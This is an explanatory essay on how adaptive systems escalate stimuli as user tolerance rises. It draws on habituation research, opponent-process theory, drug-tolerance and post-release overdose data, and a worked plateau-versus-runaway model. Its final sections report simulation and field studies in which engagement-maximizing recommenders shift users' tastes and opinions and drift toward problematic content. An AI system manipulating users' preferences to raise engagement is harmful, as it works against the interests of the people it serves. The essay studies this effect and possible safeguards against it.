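# Escalation in Systems That Adapt to a User's Rising Tolerance

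## What is tolerance, and what does it mean for a system to follow it?

Tolerance means that a person needs a stronger stimulus to get the effect that a weaker one used to give. Doctors know it best from drugs. A patient on opioids, for example, finds after some weeks that the old dose no longer works. Something similar may happen with videos, bets, praise or the electrical pulses that some patients use to relieve pain. Tolerance becomes a design problem when software delivers the stimulus and adjusts it to the user's response. To keep that response constant as the user's tolerance rises, the system may have to give more each time, which may raise tolerance further. Psychologists, doctors and computer scientists have each studied parts of this process, usually under different names.

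A mild case comes from the language-learning company Duolingo, which sends its users a daily reminder to practise. Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo* describes how the company's engineers analyzed about 200 million of these reminders over 34 days and found, as they had suspected, that a message was most persuasive when a learner had never seen it before. The messages are picked by a bandit algorithm, which chooses repeatedly from the same set of options and learns from the results which ones do best. Without correction, such an algorithm keeps sending the best message, which makes it less effective. The engineers therefore added a rule that demotes recently seen messages, and spaced the repeats with the same forgetting curve they use for vocabulary. The company reports that more learners were completing lessons within weeks. The rule adjusts to learners' fading response without making the messages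 more insistent, so there is no escalation.

### Habituation

Duolingo's engineers had encountered habituation, in which the response to a repeated stimulus weakens, then recovers after rest. The review *Habituation to pain* quotes a 2009 definition that excludes fatigue in the muscles or sense organs, so a person who stops responding because their hand is tired has not habituated. Thompson and Spencer drew up the first list of habituation's properties in 1966. According to their list, reproduced in Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation*, the response usually falls as a negative exponential function of the number of presentations, steeply at first and then more and more slowly.

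Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, took a later version of the list, with ten properties, and applied it to rewards. These are the ones that matter most for an adaptive product:

- A stimulus that comes more often produces a faster or deeper decline, and also a faster recovery once it stops.
- A weak stimulus fades faster than a strong one. A very intense stimulus may show no visible decline at all.
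- The decline is partly specific to the stimulus. In experiments by Leonard Epstein's group, responding for one food fell with repetition and rose again when a new food arrived.
- The response recovers, at least in part, when the stimulus stops for a while. After several rounds of decline and recovery, however, each new decline comes faster.
- An unrelated new event can bring back the response to the old stimulus, an effect known as dishabituation. The textbook chapter *Unlearned Adaptive Behaviors* has the example of a person who no longer startles at someone's sneezes, and startles again after a door slams.

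Repetition continues to have effects after the response has reached its lowest level, for instance by delaying recovery. This is a problem for any system that works from measured responses, because the response would look the same on day ten and day thirty, though the user might need a much longer rest by day thirty. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation can also depend on the setting, so that a response fades in one setting without fading in another.

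Laboratory animals work more for food or water when the reward comes more often. Lloyd and colleagues found the reverse when the only reward was a light coming on, and they attribute this to how quickly the light lost its appeal. Satisfied hunger or thirst cannot explain the drop, because the animals consumed nothing. The researchers think most everyday rewards, such as smiles and praise, are more like the light than the food. If they are right, an app's badges and cheerful messages should be among the quickest rewards to lose their appeal, though findings from laboratory animals may not apply to people using phones.

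### Tolerance, sensitization and hedonic adaptation

The psychologist Richard Solomon used "habituation" and "tolerance" almost interchangeably. In *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation* (1980), he puts one in brackets after the other. It is better to distinguish them. Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus of fixed strength, while tolerance is a need for a stronger stimulus to get the same response. For example, a listener who tires of a song but doesn't want it louder shows habituation without tolerance.

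In sensitization, the opposite of habituation, a response grows with repetition. To keep a sensitized user's response constant, a system would have to reduce the stimulus.

Hedonic adaptation is the return of happiness or satisfaction to a baseline after a change. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) collects experiments on it that resemble what a recommendation system does. Students who chose a sticker and put it on an everyday object were 4.5 points less happy with it three days later, on a 100-point scale. Happiness with a song fell by 15 points between the tenth second and the end of the first minute. Happiness with paintings fell by about 12 points over three fifteen-second viewings. These results are decent evidence that happiness fades over short periods, but weak evidence of tolerance, since something like a sticker has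 no obvious strength to increase.

Repetition can also increase liking, which the same authors describe as the mere-exposure effect. In one experiment, each extra exposure to a product's proportions raised their attractiveness by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The two effects can occur in sequence. *Learning by Repetition* (Agrawal and Tulabandula, 2020) models advertising with a "wear-in" period, when repetition makes a click more likely, and a "wear-out" period, when too many recent showings make it less likely. The designer has to measure which period a given user is in.

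### The opponent-process theory

*An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation* (Solomon and Corbit, 1974) offers an explanation, still used in later work on tolerance, for why a fading response would leave a person wanting more when boredom seems more likely. A stimulus sets off an emotional reaction, the *a* process, which rises quickly and ends when the stimulus ends. The *a* process sets off an opposite reaction, the *b* process, which starts late, builds slowly and dies out slowly. The person feels the difference, *a* − *b*. The feeling peaks at the start, while *b* is still near zero, and then sinks to a steady level as *b* builds, although the stimulus has not changed. When the stimulus stops, only *b* remains, and the person has an opposite feeling until *b* dies away.

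Tolerance follows if we also assume that use strengthens *b* and disuse weakens it, while *a* stays much the same. Suppose a dose produces an *a* of 10, and *b* has grown over some weeks from 2 to 8. The felt effect has dropped from 8 to 2. To feel 8 again, the person needs an *a* of 16, and the larger dose will in time strengthen *b* further. Solomon and Corbit called this the addictive cycle. They also expected doses to become more frequent, even if each dose stayed the same size, "until some asymptote is reached". So they did not assume an endless rise. Whether a rise levels off depends on how much opposition each unit of stimulus builds, and working that out takes a mathematical model.

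The best measurements in the 1974 paper come from dogs that received ten-second electric shocks. During the first few shocks, the dogs' heart rates jumped, in some cases by 150 beats per minute. When the shock ended, the heart rate often fell 20 to 30 beats below normal, then recovered within a minute. After several sessions, the shock hardly raised the heart rate, but the drop afterwards was larger, sometimes more than 50 beats below normal, and recovery took two to five minutes. The theory predicts this combination of a weaker first reaction and a larger, longer after-reaction. Much of the paper's other evidence is less rigorous, and includes common knowledge about falling in love.

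Opponent processes vary widely in strength. A dog that had eaten one M&M stopped looking for another after 15 to 30 seconds, whereas craving after opiates can last for months. Solomon and Corbit thought that some pleasures, perhaps including some aesthetic ones, might have no opponent process at all, and they conceded that they could not say in advance which. This limits the theory's use on feeds and chatbots. It gives no particular reason to expect tolerance to short videos, for example, though growing discomfort when the videos stop would be a sign of it.

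The opponent-process theory is in tension with the list of habituation properties on one point. According to the list, responses to strong stimuli fade most slowly, which suggests that raising the intensity produces a lasting response. In the opponent-process theory, heavier use builds more opposition, so raising the intensity produces a short-lived response and a greater need later. The habituation pattern may well hold within a session and the opponent-process pattern over weeks of heavy use, but neither source establishes when one gives way to the other.

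### Three ways to restore a faded response

When users respond less to a stimulus, a designer can escalate by strengthening it, switch to a different one, or pause. The last two are options because habituation is partly specific to the stimulus and recovers with rest. *Translating Behavioral Theory into Technological Interventions* (2020) describes an app that rewarded people for reporting data related to their substance use. Interviews suggested that users had grown used to its rewards, which included fish, so the designers took two remedies from learning theory, breaks and more variety. They also increased the rewards early in the study, but this was because people who dropped out at the start may never have received enough to make reporting worth the trouble. An outsider who saw only the larger rewards could easily have mistaken them for a response to tolerance.

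Other health software backs off in a similar way. The walking-prompt algorithm in *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) uses a "dosage variable" to represent the burden of past prompts. In *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*, Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025) report on a trial in which the algorithm held back reminders when earlier data suggested that they were losing their effect. The general assumption behind such designs, described in *Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, is that choosing an action often can lower its reward and leaving it alone can let the reward recover. These health research projects show that alternatives to escalation are practical, but they don't show what a commercial feed does.

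Variety may not always prevent tolerance. Solomon and Corbit describe cross-tolerance, in which a person who has become tolerant to alcohol also needs a larger dose of barbiturates, even without ever having taken them. They suggested that this might happen with any two drugs that produce very similar feelings. If the same holds for media, viewers who have become tolerant to one kind of thrill may also respond less to a new video that aims for it, and only a video that produces a different feeling would be novel to them.

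### The adjustment loop

A system follows tolerance when it repeatedly delivers something, measures the response, and updates its setting or its estimate of the user, using a rule that raises the level when the response falls. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a missing response can mean that the person has disengaged, which complicates the measurement. A rule that treated every missing response as tolerance would escalate most for people who were already disengaging.

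Users can raise the level themselves by turning up a stimulator or searching for something stronger. Software can raise it for each user separately, based on that user's own record. A company can raise it for everyone by testing designs. Duolingo, for example, tries each new message on a small number of learners and keeps only the best. If more forceful messages tended to win tests of this kind, the whole pool would grow more forceful over the years, even though no algorithm had raised the level for any single person. However, Duolingo found that a message does well partly because it is new, so a stronger design might win because of its novelty and be wrongly judged to have won because of its strength.

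### What can rise: intensity, dose and share

"More" can refer to intensity, dose, or share. Intensity is the strength of a single item or pulse. Dose is the total over a period, or intensity multiplied by how often and how long. Share is the proportion of everything the user receives that is on one theme. *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines the dose of one action as its potency added up over its duration, and then tracks how often the action recurs. In its simulation, rapid repetition at an unchanged potency was enough to push a person's mood below its normal baseline, where it roughly leveled off until the behavior stopped.

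Suppose someone watches twenty two-minute videos a day, and five of them are about dieting, each rated 3 on a ten-point scale of extremity. The daily dose of dieting content is 5 × 2 × 3 = 30. It doubles to 60 if the five videos rise to an extremity of 6, or if the person watches forty videos of the same mix and extremity. It triples to 90 if fifteen of the twenty videos are about dieting, even if they are no more extreme and total viewing time stays the same. Only the first change raises intensity. The second raises viewing time, and the third raises the share of videos about dieting. A study that measures only one of these quantities can miss a rise in another, and a limit on one does not limit the others.

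### Other explanations for a rise

Even a well-measured rise may come from the system learning a fixed taste rather than from tolerance. A new user who has always liked violent films will get mild suggestions at first and stronger ones as the system's estimate of their taste improves. The rise stops once the estimate is accurate, and the user's response to the mild films was low from the start rather than fading over time. Curmei and colleagues note that much research on recommendation systems assumes fixed preferences. Models built on that assumption can produce only this kind of rise.

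The level can also rise because the user's condition has changed. A pain patient may need more current because the disease has worsened, and a gambler who chases losses raises the stakes because the debt has grown. A break helps distinguish these cases from tolerance, which should ease with rest, while the disease and the debt will remain.

If people who prefer mild content leave a platform, the average intensity of what the remaining users watch goes up, even though nobody's viewing has changed. Researchers can rule out this self-selection effect by following the same individuals over time and keeping track of who left.

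Wanted progress is the hardest alternative to distinguish from tolerance. A runner's weekly distance rises, and so does the difficulty of a language course. The runner's body has adapted, and the old distance has less effect than it used to, so on a chart this looks just like tolerance. But the runner wants the longer distance for its own sake, while someone with tolerance wants the old feeling back and needs more to get it. A researcher can't tell which it is from usage data and would have to ask the person.

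## When does following a user's tolerance lead to a plateau, and when to runaway?

A system that raises intensity to offset tolerance reaches a plateau if tolerance fades quickly enough compared with how fast it builds. Otherwise, intensity keeps rising unless something else stops it. A small model with invented numbers illustrates where the boundary lies, though real tolerance is more complicated.

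### A model with two rates

Let *x* be the intensity that the system delivers and *A* the user's tolerance, in the same units. The felt effect is the difference, *x* − *A*. At each exposure, a fraction δ of the existing tolerance fades, and the stimulus adds new tolerance in proportion to its intensity, at a rate α:

*A*(next) = (1 − δ)*A* + α*x*

Suppose first that the intensity *x* never changes. Tolerance *A* then rises until the loss at each step, δ*A*, equals the gain, α*x*. It settles at *kx*, where *k* = α/δ is the adaptation ratio, the long-run tolerance per unit of sustained intensity. At *k* = 0.5, a constant intensity of 20 eventually builds a tolerance of 10 and leaves a felt effect of 10. Tolerance to a constant stimulus always levels off in this model, however large *k* is. It also leveled off in the mood simulation by Henry and colleagues, which held potency fixed.

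Now suppose that the system holds the felt effect at a target, f*. It has to deliver *x* = *A* + f*, so every gain in tolerance raises the intensity, and the higher intensity builds more tolerance. Putting this rule into the equation gives:

*A*(next) = (1 − δ + α)*A* + αf*

If *k* is below 1, intensity settles at f*/(1 − *k*). If *k* equals 1, it rises by αf* at every step. If *k* is above 1, it grows exponentially. The table shows four cases with a target of 10, δ = 0.10 and no tolerance at the start.

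| α | *k* | Intensity after 10 steps | After 100 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 14 | 20 | settles at 20 |
| 0.08 | 0.8 | 17 | 45 | settles at 50 |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 20 | 110 | rises by 1 per step |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 23 | about 385 | grows by about 2% per step |

The four cases still look much alike after ten steps, so a short record of rising intensity is poor evidence of runaway. The felt effect doesn't distinguish them either, because it is 10 at every step in every case. At α = 0.08, the intensity would rise from 10 to 50 without the user noticing any change, and any harm that depends on intensity would rise with it.

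The plateau is very sensitive to *k* near the boundary. It is 50 at *k* = 0.8, 100 at 0.9 and 200 at 0.95. A researcher who knew only that *k* was between 0.8 and 1 could not tell whether to expect a fivefold rise or an endless one.

Lowering the target or closing only part of the gap at each step does not move the boundary between plateau and runaway. Halving the target halves the plateau, but when *k* is above 1 the intensity still eventually grows at the same percentage rate. If the system closes only part of the gap at each step, intensity rises more slowly but still approaches the same plateau or runs away.

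Session frequency changes *k*, because α and δ are rates per exposure. Suppose the user with α = 0.05 goes from one session a day to two, and each session still adds as much tolerance as before. Tolerance now has only half a day to fade between sessions, so δ falls from 0.10 to about 0.051 and *k* rises from 0.5 to about 0.97. The plateau rises from 20 to about 390, although intensity would take almost nine months to get halfway there.

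### Adding a ceiling

A ceiling, such as a limit on stakes or on a stimulator's current, stops the rise in every case. How much of the effect the user then loses depends on *k*, because the felt effect at a constant intensity settles at (1 − *k*) times that intensity.

If intensity has a ceiling of 30, it never reaches that ceiling at α = 0.05. At α = 0.08, it reaches the ceiling after about 35 steps, and the felt effect then falls from 10 to 6. At α = 0.10, the felt effect falls to zero, so the user eventually feels nothing while still receiving an intensity of 30. At α = 0.12, the felt effect falls to −6, so even during exposure the user feels worse than before ever starting.

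A higher ceiling would not preserve the felt effect for the user at α = 0.10. Intensity would take 50 steps to reach a ceiling of 60, compared with 20 steps to reach 30, and the felt effect would still go to zero. When *k* is 1 or more, no constant intensity provides a lasting effect, so the designer can only delay the loss.

### Ratchets and breaks

The rule *x* = *A* + f* raises the intensity when tolerance rises and lowers it when tolerance falls. A ratchet raises the intensity when the felt effect is below target, but does not lower it when the felt effect is above target.

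A symmetric rule and a ratchet behave differently after a break. Suppose α = 0.05 and the user has settled at an intensity of 20 and a tolerance of 10. Fourteen steps without exposure cut the tolerance to about 2.3. A symmetric rule would resume at 12.3 and deliver the usual effect of 10. A ratchet resumes at 20 and delivers a felt effect of about 17.7. The excess then shrinks as tolerance rebuilds, but it would not appear in a log of intensities, which would show 20 at every session.

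The excess is larger after a longer climb. At α = 0.10, intensity reaches 110 after 100 steps. If a ratchet resumes at that intensity after the same break, the felt effect is about 87, almost nine times the target.

Noise also makes a ratchet overshoot. Suppose readings of the felt effect vary by 2 points in either direction for reasons unrelated to tolerance, such as a distracted user. The ratchet raises the intensity after each reading below the target but never lowers it after a high one, so the intensity rises until even the lowest readings meet the target. Without tolerance, it rises from 10 to 12. At *k* = 0.8, tolerance magnifies the error, and the plateau rises from 50 to 60.

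### Returning to an old drug dose

People who return to their old opioid dose after abstinence are in the same position as the ratchet's user. *A conceptual model for understanding post-release opioid-related overdose risk* explains that tolerance to the euphoria leads users to raise the dose, and abstinence then quickly removes their tolerance to the drug's suppression of breathing. A dose they could survive before the break may now kill them. The paper cites an analysis of hair from people who had died of heroin overdoses. Those who had been abstinent beforehand had less morphine in their hair than active users, as expected if lower doses can kill after a break.

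Release from prison provides the largest body of evidence. The review *Drug use among people in prison* reports that many people resume drug use at about their earlier level after release. Borschmann and Kinner pooled records on 1.47 million people released in eight countries in *Rates and causes of death after release from incarceration*. Alcohol and drug poisoning killed them at a rate of 657 per 100,000 person-years in the first week, compared with 146 over the whole follow-up. It was the only cause of death whose rate peaked in that week. The study excluded the day of release because some records appeared to count deaths in custody as deaths on that day.

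*Characteristics of deaths due to drug-related causes among individuals recently released from prison* (Roberts, Strang and Copeland, 2026) examined 597 such deaths in the United Kingdom. Of the 309 for which the time between release and death was known, 140 occurred on the day of release or the day after. Opioids contributed to 91% of the 597 deaths.

This timing fits a loss of tolerance, but release also changes much else. For *Expected to happen*, researchers interviewed people with opioid use disorder who had recently left jail. Most blamed overdoses on lost tolerance, and one said the main reason was that people try to take the same amount as before. Most also mentioned an unpredictable drug supply. Participants said that taking medication for opioid use disorder in jail had protected them against losing tolerance. This somewhat further supports the tolerance explanation, though the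 medication also treats the addiction itself.

The model simplifies by using one tolerance for every effect. An opioid user has at least two, one to euphoria and one to slowed breathing, and they may build and fade at different speeds. A system that measured only the felt effect could keep it steady while the margin of safety on another effect shrank.

### Peper's model of drug tolerance

In *A theory of drug tolerance and dependence I*, the medical physicist Abraham Peper (2004) treats tolerance as something the body learns. Over repeated doses, the body gets better at counteracting the drug while the drug is present. In one of his simulations, the dose rises every day for twenty days to keep the effect roughly constant, as it would in a system that follows a user's tolerance. The dips below baseline between doses deepen as tolerance grows.

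Another simulation by Peper provides a rough check on the small model. Once tolerance has developed, he cuts the dose by 20%. The effect collapses at first, then settles 20% below its old level. When he restores the old dose, the effect jumps to about twice its normal size before tolerance adjusts. The small model behaves in nearly the same way at *k* = 0.8. Cutting the intensity from 50 to 40 reduces the felt effect from 10 to zero, and it then recovers to 8. Restoring the intensity to 50 raises the effect to 18 at first.

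The two models agree here because Peper sets the loop gain, the strength of the body's feedback, to 4, which he calls a common value in physiology. A simple feedback loop with that gain leaves one-fifth of a disturbance in place, and so does *k* = 0.8. Peper also observes that in drug tolerance "a substantial drug effect will nearly always remain". If he is right, *k* is below 1 for most drugs, and a system that followed tolerance would normally reach a plateau, though perhaps a high one.

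The equations in Peper's *A theory of drug tolerance and dependence II* (2004) suggest a deeper reason to expect a plateau. In them, the body's regulator responds to the effect it senses after its own counteraction. In the small model, tolerance builds from the raw intensity. If it built from the felt effect instead, a system that held that effect at 10 would also hold the build-up constant, and fading would eventually balance it. No build-up rate, however high, would then produce runaway.

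Whether runaway is possible may therefore depend on what drives tolerance. The opponent-process theory is closer to the small model, because the opposing reaction responds to the initial one, and a larger dose produces a larger initial reaction even in a tolerant user. Usage data alone will not easily distinguish the two accounts, since both predict a rise at first.

Peper would also object that the small model ignores setting. He argues that the body counteracts a drug mainly when it detects or expects the drug, and cites evidence that heroin can have a much larger, sometimes lethal, effect when the user takes it somewhere unfamiliar. A change of setting could therefore make the felt effect jump as it would after a break, even if the user had not missed a day.

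### Ratios instead of differences

The small model subtracts tolerance from intensity. It could instead divide intensity by tolerance, so that tolerance weakens every stimulus by the same proportion. Peper describes habituation as a multiplicative weakening of the response, whereas he classifies drug tolerance as adaptation, an additive counteraction. By his classification, a model of videos that lose their appeal through habituation would need to divide.

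If the felt effect is instead *x*/(1 + *A*) and the equation for tolerance is unchanged, a constant intensity leaves a felt effect of *x*/(1 + *kx*), which can approach 1/*k* but never reach it. With δ = 0.10 and α = 0.005, *k* is 0.05 and the limit is 20. A target of 10 leads to a plateau at an intensity of 20, and a target of 16 to a plateau at 80. A target of 20 or more leads to runaway. For a target f*, the plateau is at an intensity of f*/(1 − *k*f*), and it exists only if *k*f* is below 1.

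The outcome now depends partly on the target, so a designer could turn runaway into a plateau by aiming for a weaker effect, which was impossible in the difference version. Ceilings also reduce the felt effect less. A ceiling of 30 leaves a felt effect of 12, and no ceiling above zero removes it completely. Breaks are still a problem, because a ratchet that resumes at 20 after 14 steps off delivers a felt effect of about 16 to a user whose target is 10.

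### Becker and Murphy's rational addict

Economists have found a similar boundary in the behavior of people who set their own doses. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, describe a person who plans consumption over a lifetime to get the most satisfaction from it. Past consumption of cigarettes, for example, adds to a stock *S*, which fades at a rate δ. In its simplest form, with *c* as current consumption:

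change in *S* = *c* − δ*S*

Consumption is steady when *c* = δ*S*. Near such a point, the person's best plan relates consumption to the stock by a straight line. A small increase in consumption dies away if this line is less steep than the line *c* = δ*S*, and leads to further increases if it is steeper. For a tolerance-following system the slope is α, so the condition for a plateau is again α < δ.

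The line's steepness has a different source in Becker and Murphy's model, where it depends on the person's preferences. The line steepens when past consumption makes further consumption more valuable, or when the person cares little about the future. They distinguish the first effect from tolerance, which only makes the same amount less satisfying. A tolerant smoker might decide that cigarettes are no longer worth the money. A system with a fixed target makes up the shortfall every time, regardless of later consequences, and in that respect resembles their extreme case of a consumer who ignores the future.

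In the small model, faster fading makes a plateau more likely, but Becker and Murphy conclude that it increases the potential for addiction, because a planner has less reason to worry about a stock that will soon be gone.

In Becker and Murphy's model, an unstable steady level is a threshold. Consumption keeps rising if it starts above that level and falls toward zero if it starts below. If the line bends and flattens at high consumption, the rise ends at a second, stable level. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why many people smoke either heavily or not at all, and how a period of stress can lead to a permanent addiction. Tolerance-following systems could behave the same way if *k* were above 1 at low intensity and below 1 at high intensity. Intensity would then appear to run away but settle at a high plateau. The model can also produce cycles of bingeing and restraint if it has two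 stocks that fade at different speeds, such as an eating habit and body weight.

The theory has many critics. Ole Rogeberg, in a message that Gelman (2009) published, ridicules its assumption that people inject heroin at increasing rates because they have worked out that this is the best plan for their lives. This is a strong objection to the theory's psychology, but it does not affect the stability condition, because any rule with the same slope has the same outcome, whether a planner, an impulsive user or a program follows it.

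### What is hard to measure

Tests of the rational addiction model on real consumption data can easily give wrong results. *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox* (Dragone and Raggi, 2020) discusses an earlier study of Canadian data in which milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes under the standard test. Steady habits and aggregated data can produce false signs of addiction in that test. Dragone and Raggi propose a different equation, which classifies cigarettes as addictive and milk as merely habitual.

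The estimates are also hard to interpret. Laporte, Dass and Ferguson (2017), in *Is the Rational Addiction model inherently impossible to estimate?*, suggest that the strange discount rates in this literature may come from the mathematics of the model. Piccoli and Tiezzi (2020), in *Rational Addiction and Time Consistency*, point out that the standard equation cannot distinguish people who stick to their plans from people whose preferences change over time. If researchers struggle to identify addiction in cigarette purchases, they should expect trouble estimating *k* from an app's logs, where clicks or viewing time have to stand in for the felt effect.

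Peper's models have separate time constants for the growth and decline of tolerance, much like α and δ, but they do not supply the missing numbers, because he chose the values for clarity and did not fit them to a particular drug. He also includes a slower adaptation that may take weeks, months or even years. A trial of a few weeks could miss it, and the estimate of *k* would then be too low.

The model's fading rate, δ, may shrink with long exposure, because repetition can continue to delay recovery after a response has reached its lowest level. If δ fell from 0.10 to 0.05 while α stayed at 0.05, *k* would rise from 0.5 to 1, and a user on a stable plateau would start to climb again.

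The most direct way to measure δ is to withhold the stimulus for different lengths of time, then reintroduce it, starting at a low intensity, and measure the response. Few companies have a reason to run this test, since it means asking users to stay away from their product.

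## Would a system that learns from engagement choose to escalate?

In the small model, the system had instructions to hold the felt effect at a target. Companies usually train a feed to maximize clicks, viewing time or return visits instead, and it may contain no estimate of tolerance. Such a system escalates only if stronger content increases whatever the company measures. In some theoretical models, users come to like whatever they see, so the system gets more engagement by going further in the same direction. In others, users get bored, so the system does best by rotating among options. Most of this work dates from before 2025 and consists of mathematics and simulation. The few tests on deployed platforms did not measure tolerance.

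### Looking one click ahead or many

A myopic recommender picks the item most likely to get the next click. A long-horizon recommender also counts the engagement that follows. It often uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over time. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out that a long-horizon system has an incentive to change its users' tastes. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content serves them or because strong tastes produce more engagement than mild ones. A system that moves people toward those tastes gets more engagement later, even if nobody designed it to do so.

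Looking further ahead can also discourage escalation. Suppose engagement equals the felt effect in the small model, and the system can choose any intensity up to the strongest item in its catalogue. One extra unit of intensity adds 1 to the felt effect today, but it also builds tolerance, which lowers the felt effect in later sessions by a total of *k*. A myopic system ignores that loss and always picks the strongest item. A long-horizon system does the same if *k* is below 1, because it still gains 1 − *k* overall. If *k* is above 1, it loses overall and should pick the weakest item, provided its horizon is long enough. With α = 0.12 and δ = 0.10, the later losses outweigh the gain only after 18 further sessions, so a system that counted fewer would still choose the strongest item.

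Each system goes straight to the strongest or the mildest content, unlike the target-following rule, which climbed step by step. A gradual rise requires some reason to start with mild content, such as users who reject strong content until milder content has changed their taste.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a long-horizon system already in use on several parts of Pinterest, the image-sharing service. Its rewards cover deeper engagement within a session, patterns of negative engagement, and new uses of the service beyond a person's established interests. In randomized tests, the rewards improved measures of engagement and retention. The reward for new uses favors breadth, so in this case planning for the longer term seems to have led the company toward variety, but none of the three rewards measures how intense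 the content is.

### Models in which exposure increases liking

*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) gives a simple model of self-reinforcing taste. A user's affinity for an item runs from −1 to 1. Each time they consume an item, their taste moves toward it if they already like it and away from it if they dislike it. If a user starts with an affinity of 0.2 for a video and the model's step size is 0.1, their affinity rises to about 0.47 after ten showings and about 0.96 after thirty.

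This makes maximizing ratings almost trivial. The system can pick any item the user mildly likes and keep showing it, because repetition alone raises the response. The model therefore predicts that one kind of content will crowd out the rest, but gives no reason to expect that content to become more intense. Dean and Morgenstern think the more useful problem is how to recommend things people enjoy without changing their tastes. They show that a suitable mix of items can keep a known taste roughly where it started, provided the catalogue is varied enough.

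*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) models a news service that shows headlines for or against a policy. The user's opinion runs from −1 to 1. In one example, each new opinion is a weighted average of the original opinion (15%), the current one (70%) and the latest headline (15%). The user clicks more often on headlines that match their opinion, and the service shows the side with the better click record 95% of the time.

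According to their formulas, a user who starts at 0.30 and gets mostly favorable headlines settles at 0.60 and clicks on 77% of them. With random headlines, the same user would settle at 0.15 and click on half. So the personalized service makes the opinion more extreme and gets more clicks as a result, although it never plans ahead and only repeats what has worked. If early clicks happen to favor the other side, the user can end up at −0.30. If the service showed the less successful side 25% of the time, the opinion would settle at 0.40 instead of 0.60, but the user would click on only 60% of headlines.

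The opinion settles because the original one keeps pulling it back. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, left out any such pull and found no plateau. They studied matrix factorization, a common method that represents each user and each item as a short list of numbers and predicts liking from how well the two lists match. They assumed that users drift, so that when the system predicts a user will like an item, the real chance is slightly higher than predicted, and when it predicts dislike, slightly lower. The system corrects its estimate after each response, but the user drifts again and the estimate is again too cautious. Under a mild condition on the catalogue, the only resting point is a user with no preferences at all, and any small preference moves the system away from it. They call this result preference amplification.

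In their proof, the estimated preferences grow stronger. A fan of gardening videos would become a more certain fan of gardening videos. Recommendations can become more extreme only if the catalogue contains extreme items that the model scores highly, as it did in their simulation. Of the 100,000 simulated items, 1% represented problematic content. Every feature of these items was between 0.8 and 1, while the features of ordinary items ranged from −1 to 0.8. The simulated users started with a positive preference on every feature. The recommender shifted steadily toward the problematic items, even when they made up only 0.1% of the catalogue. Ordinary items that appealed to these users at the start acted as a "bridge" to the problematic ones.

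This result depends heavily on the scoring. Predicted liking rises with a weighted sum of an item's features, so for these users every problematic item outscores every ordinary one from the first round. The model cannot represent a person who enjoys moderate violence but dislikes extreme violence. The simulation is therefore good evidence that a recommender can find rare items at the far end of a taste, but weak evidence that people's tastes extend that far.

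Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a test on real Facebook users for whom borderline nudity had averaged more than 25% of the videos shown over a week. For about 37,000 of them, the system cut the score of such videos to a tenth, and a control group of the same size kept the normal feed. Over three weeks, the treated group saw progressively less of this content, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. If the feed had been showing the most engaging amount, cutting it should have lowered engagement, so by this measure, at least, the system had gone past the point that served the company. The measure is imperfect, though, because people may watch a borderline video to the end without wanting to comment on it.

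### Penalizing changes in taste

Carroll and colleagues compared how much long-horizon and myopic systems change people. They simulated users who started with similar tastes, and made users with certain other tastes more predictable and therefore more profitable to serve. The long-horizon system pushed most users strongly toward one region of taste, and the myopic system did the same but much more weakly.

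To measure the change, the researchers added two scores for the items users chose, one based on the tastes users had at the start and the other on the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. They call shifts toward either reference point "safe", but only in the sense that the recommender did not cause them. They then trained versions of the recommenders to do well on all three scores. The table shows the results when the system had full access to the simulated users.

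| System | Engagement | Scored by original tastes | Scored by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got more engagement than the myopic one by leading people to things their earlier selves would, on average, not have valued. The penalty fixed this but cut engagement by about 30%, to slightly below the myopic system's level. Companies would notice a loss of that size, although the figure on a real platform could be very different. The penalty also worked when the system had to learn from past behavior how users change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change people, so their simulation shows that the incentive can matter but not how often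 it does.

### Models in which options wear out

If repetition makes people like things less, the same pursuit of engagement can lead to rotation. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, gave each option its own satiation level *s*, a measure of how tired of it the user has become. Apart from random noise, the level changes after each round as follows:

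*s*(next) = γ(*s* + *u*)

Here *u* is 1 if the system has just chosen the option and 0 otherwise, and γ is the fraction of satiation that remains from one round to the next. Choosing the option gives a reward of *b* − λ*s*, where *b* is the reward when the option is fresh and λ is how much each unit of satiation *s* reduces the reward.

Take two equally good videos with *b* = 10, λ = 4 and γ = 0.5. After one showing, the first video's satiation is 0.5, and a second showing would pay 8. The other video is still fresh and pays 10. Over six rounds, repeating one video and alternating between the two compare like this:

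| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat one | 10 | 8 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 6.13 | 43.9 |
| Alternate | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8.75 | 8.75 | 55.5 |

In the long run, repetition yields an average reward of 6 per round and alternation about 8.7. Even a greedy system, which always picks the option with the highest next reward, would alternate here. Leqi and colleagues proved that when all options have the same value and satiation, greedy choice leads to a fixed rotation and no other policy does better. A system can follow this rotation without an estimate of how fast people tire of things.

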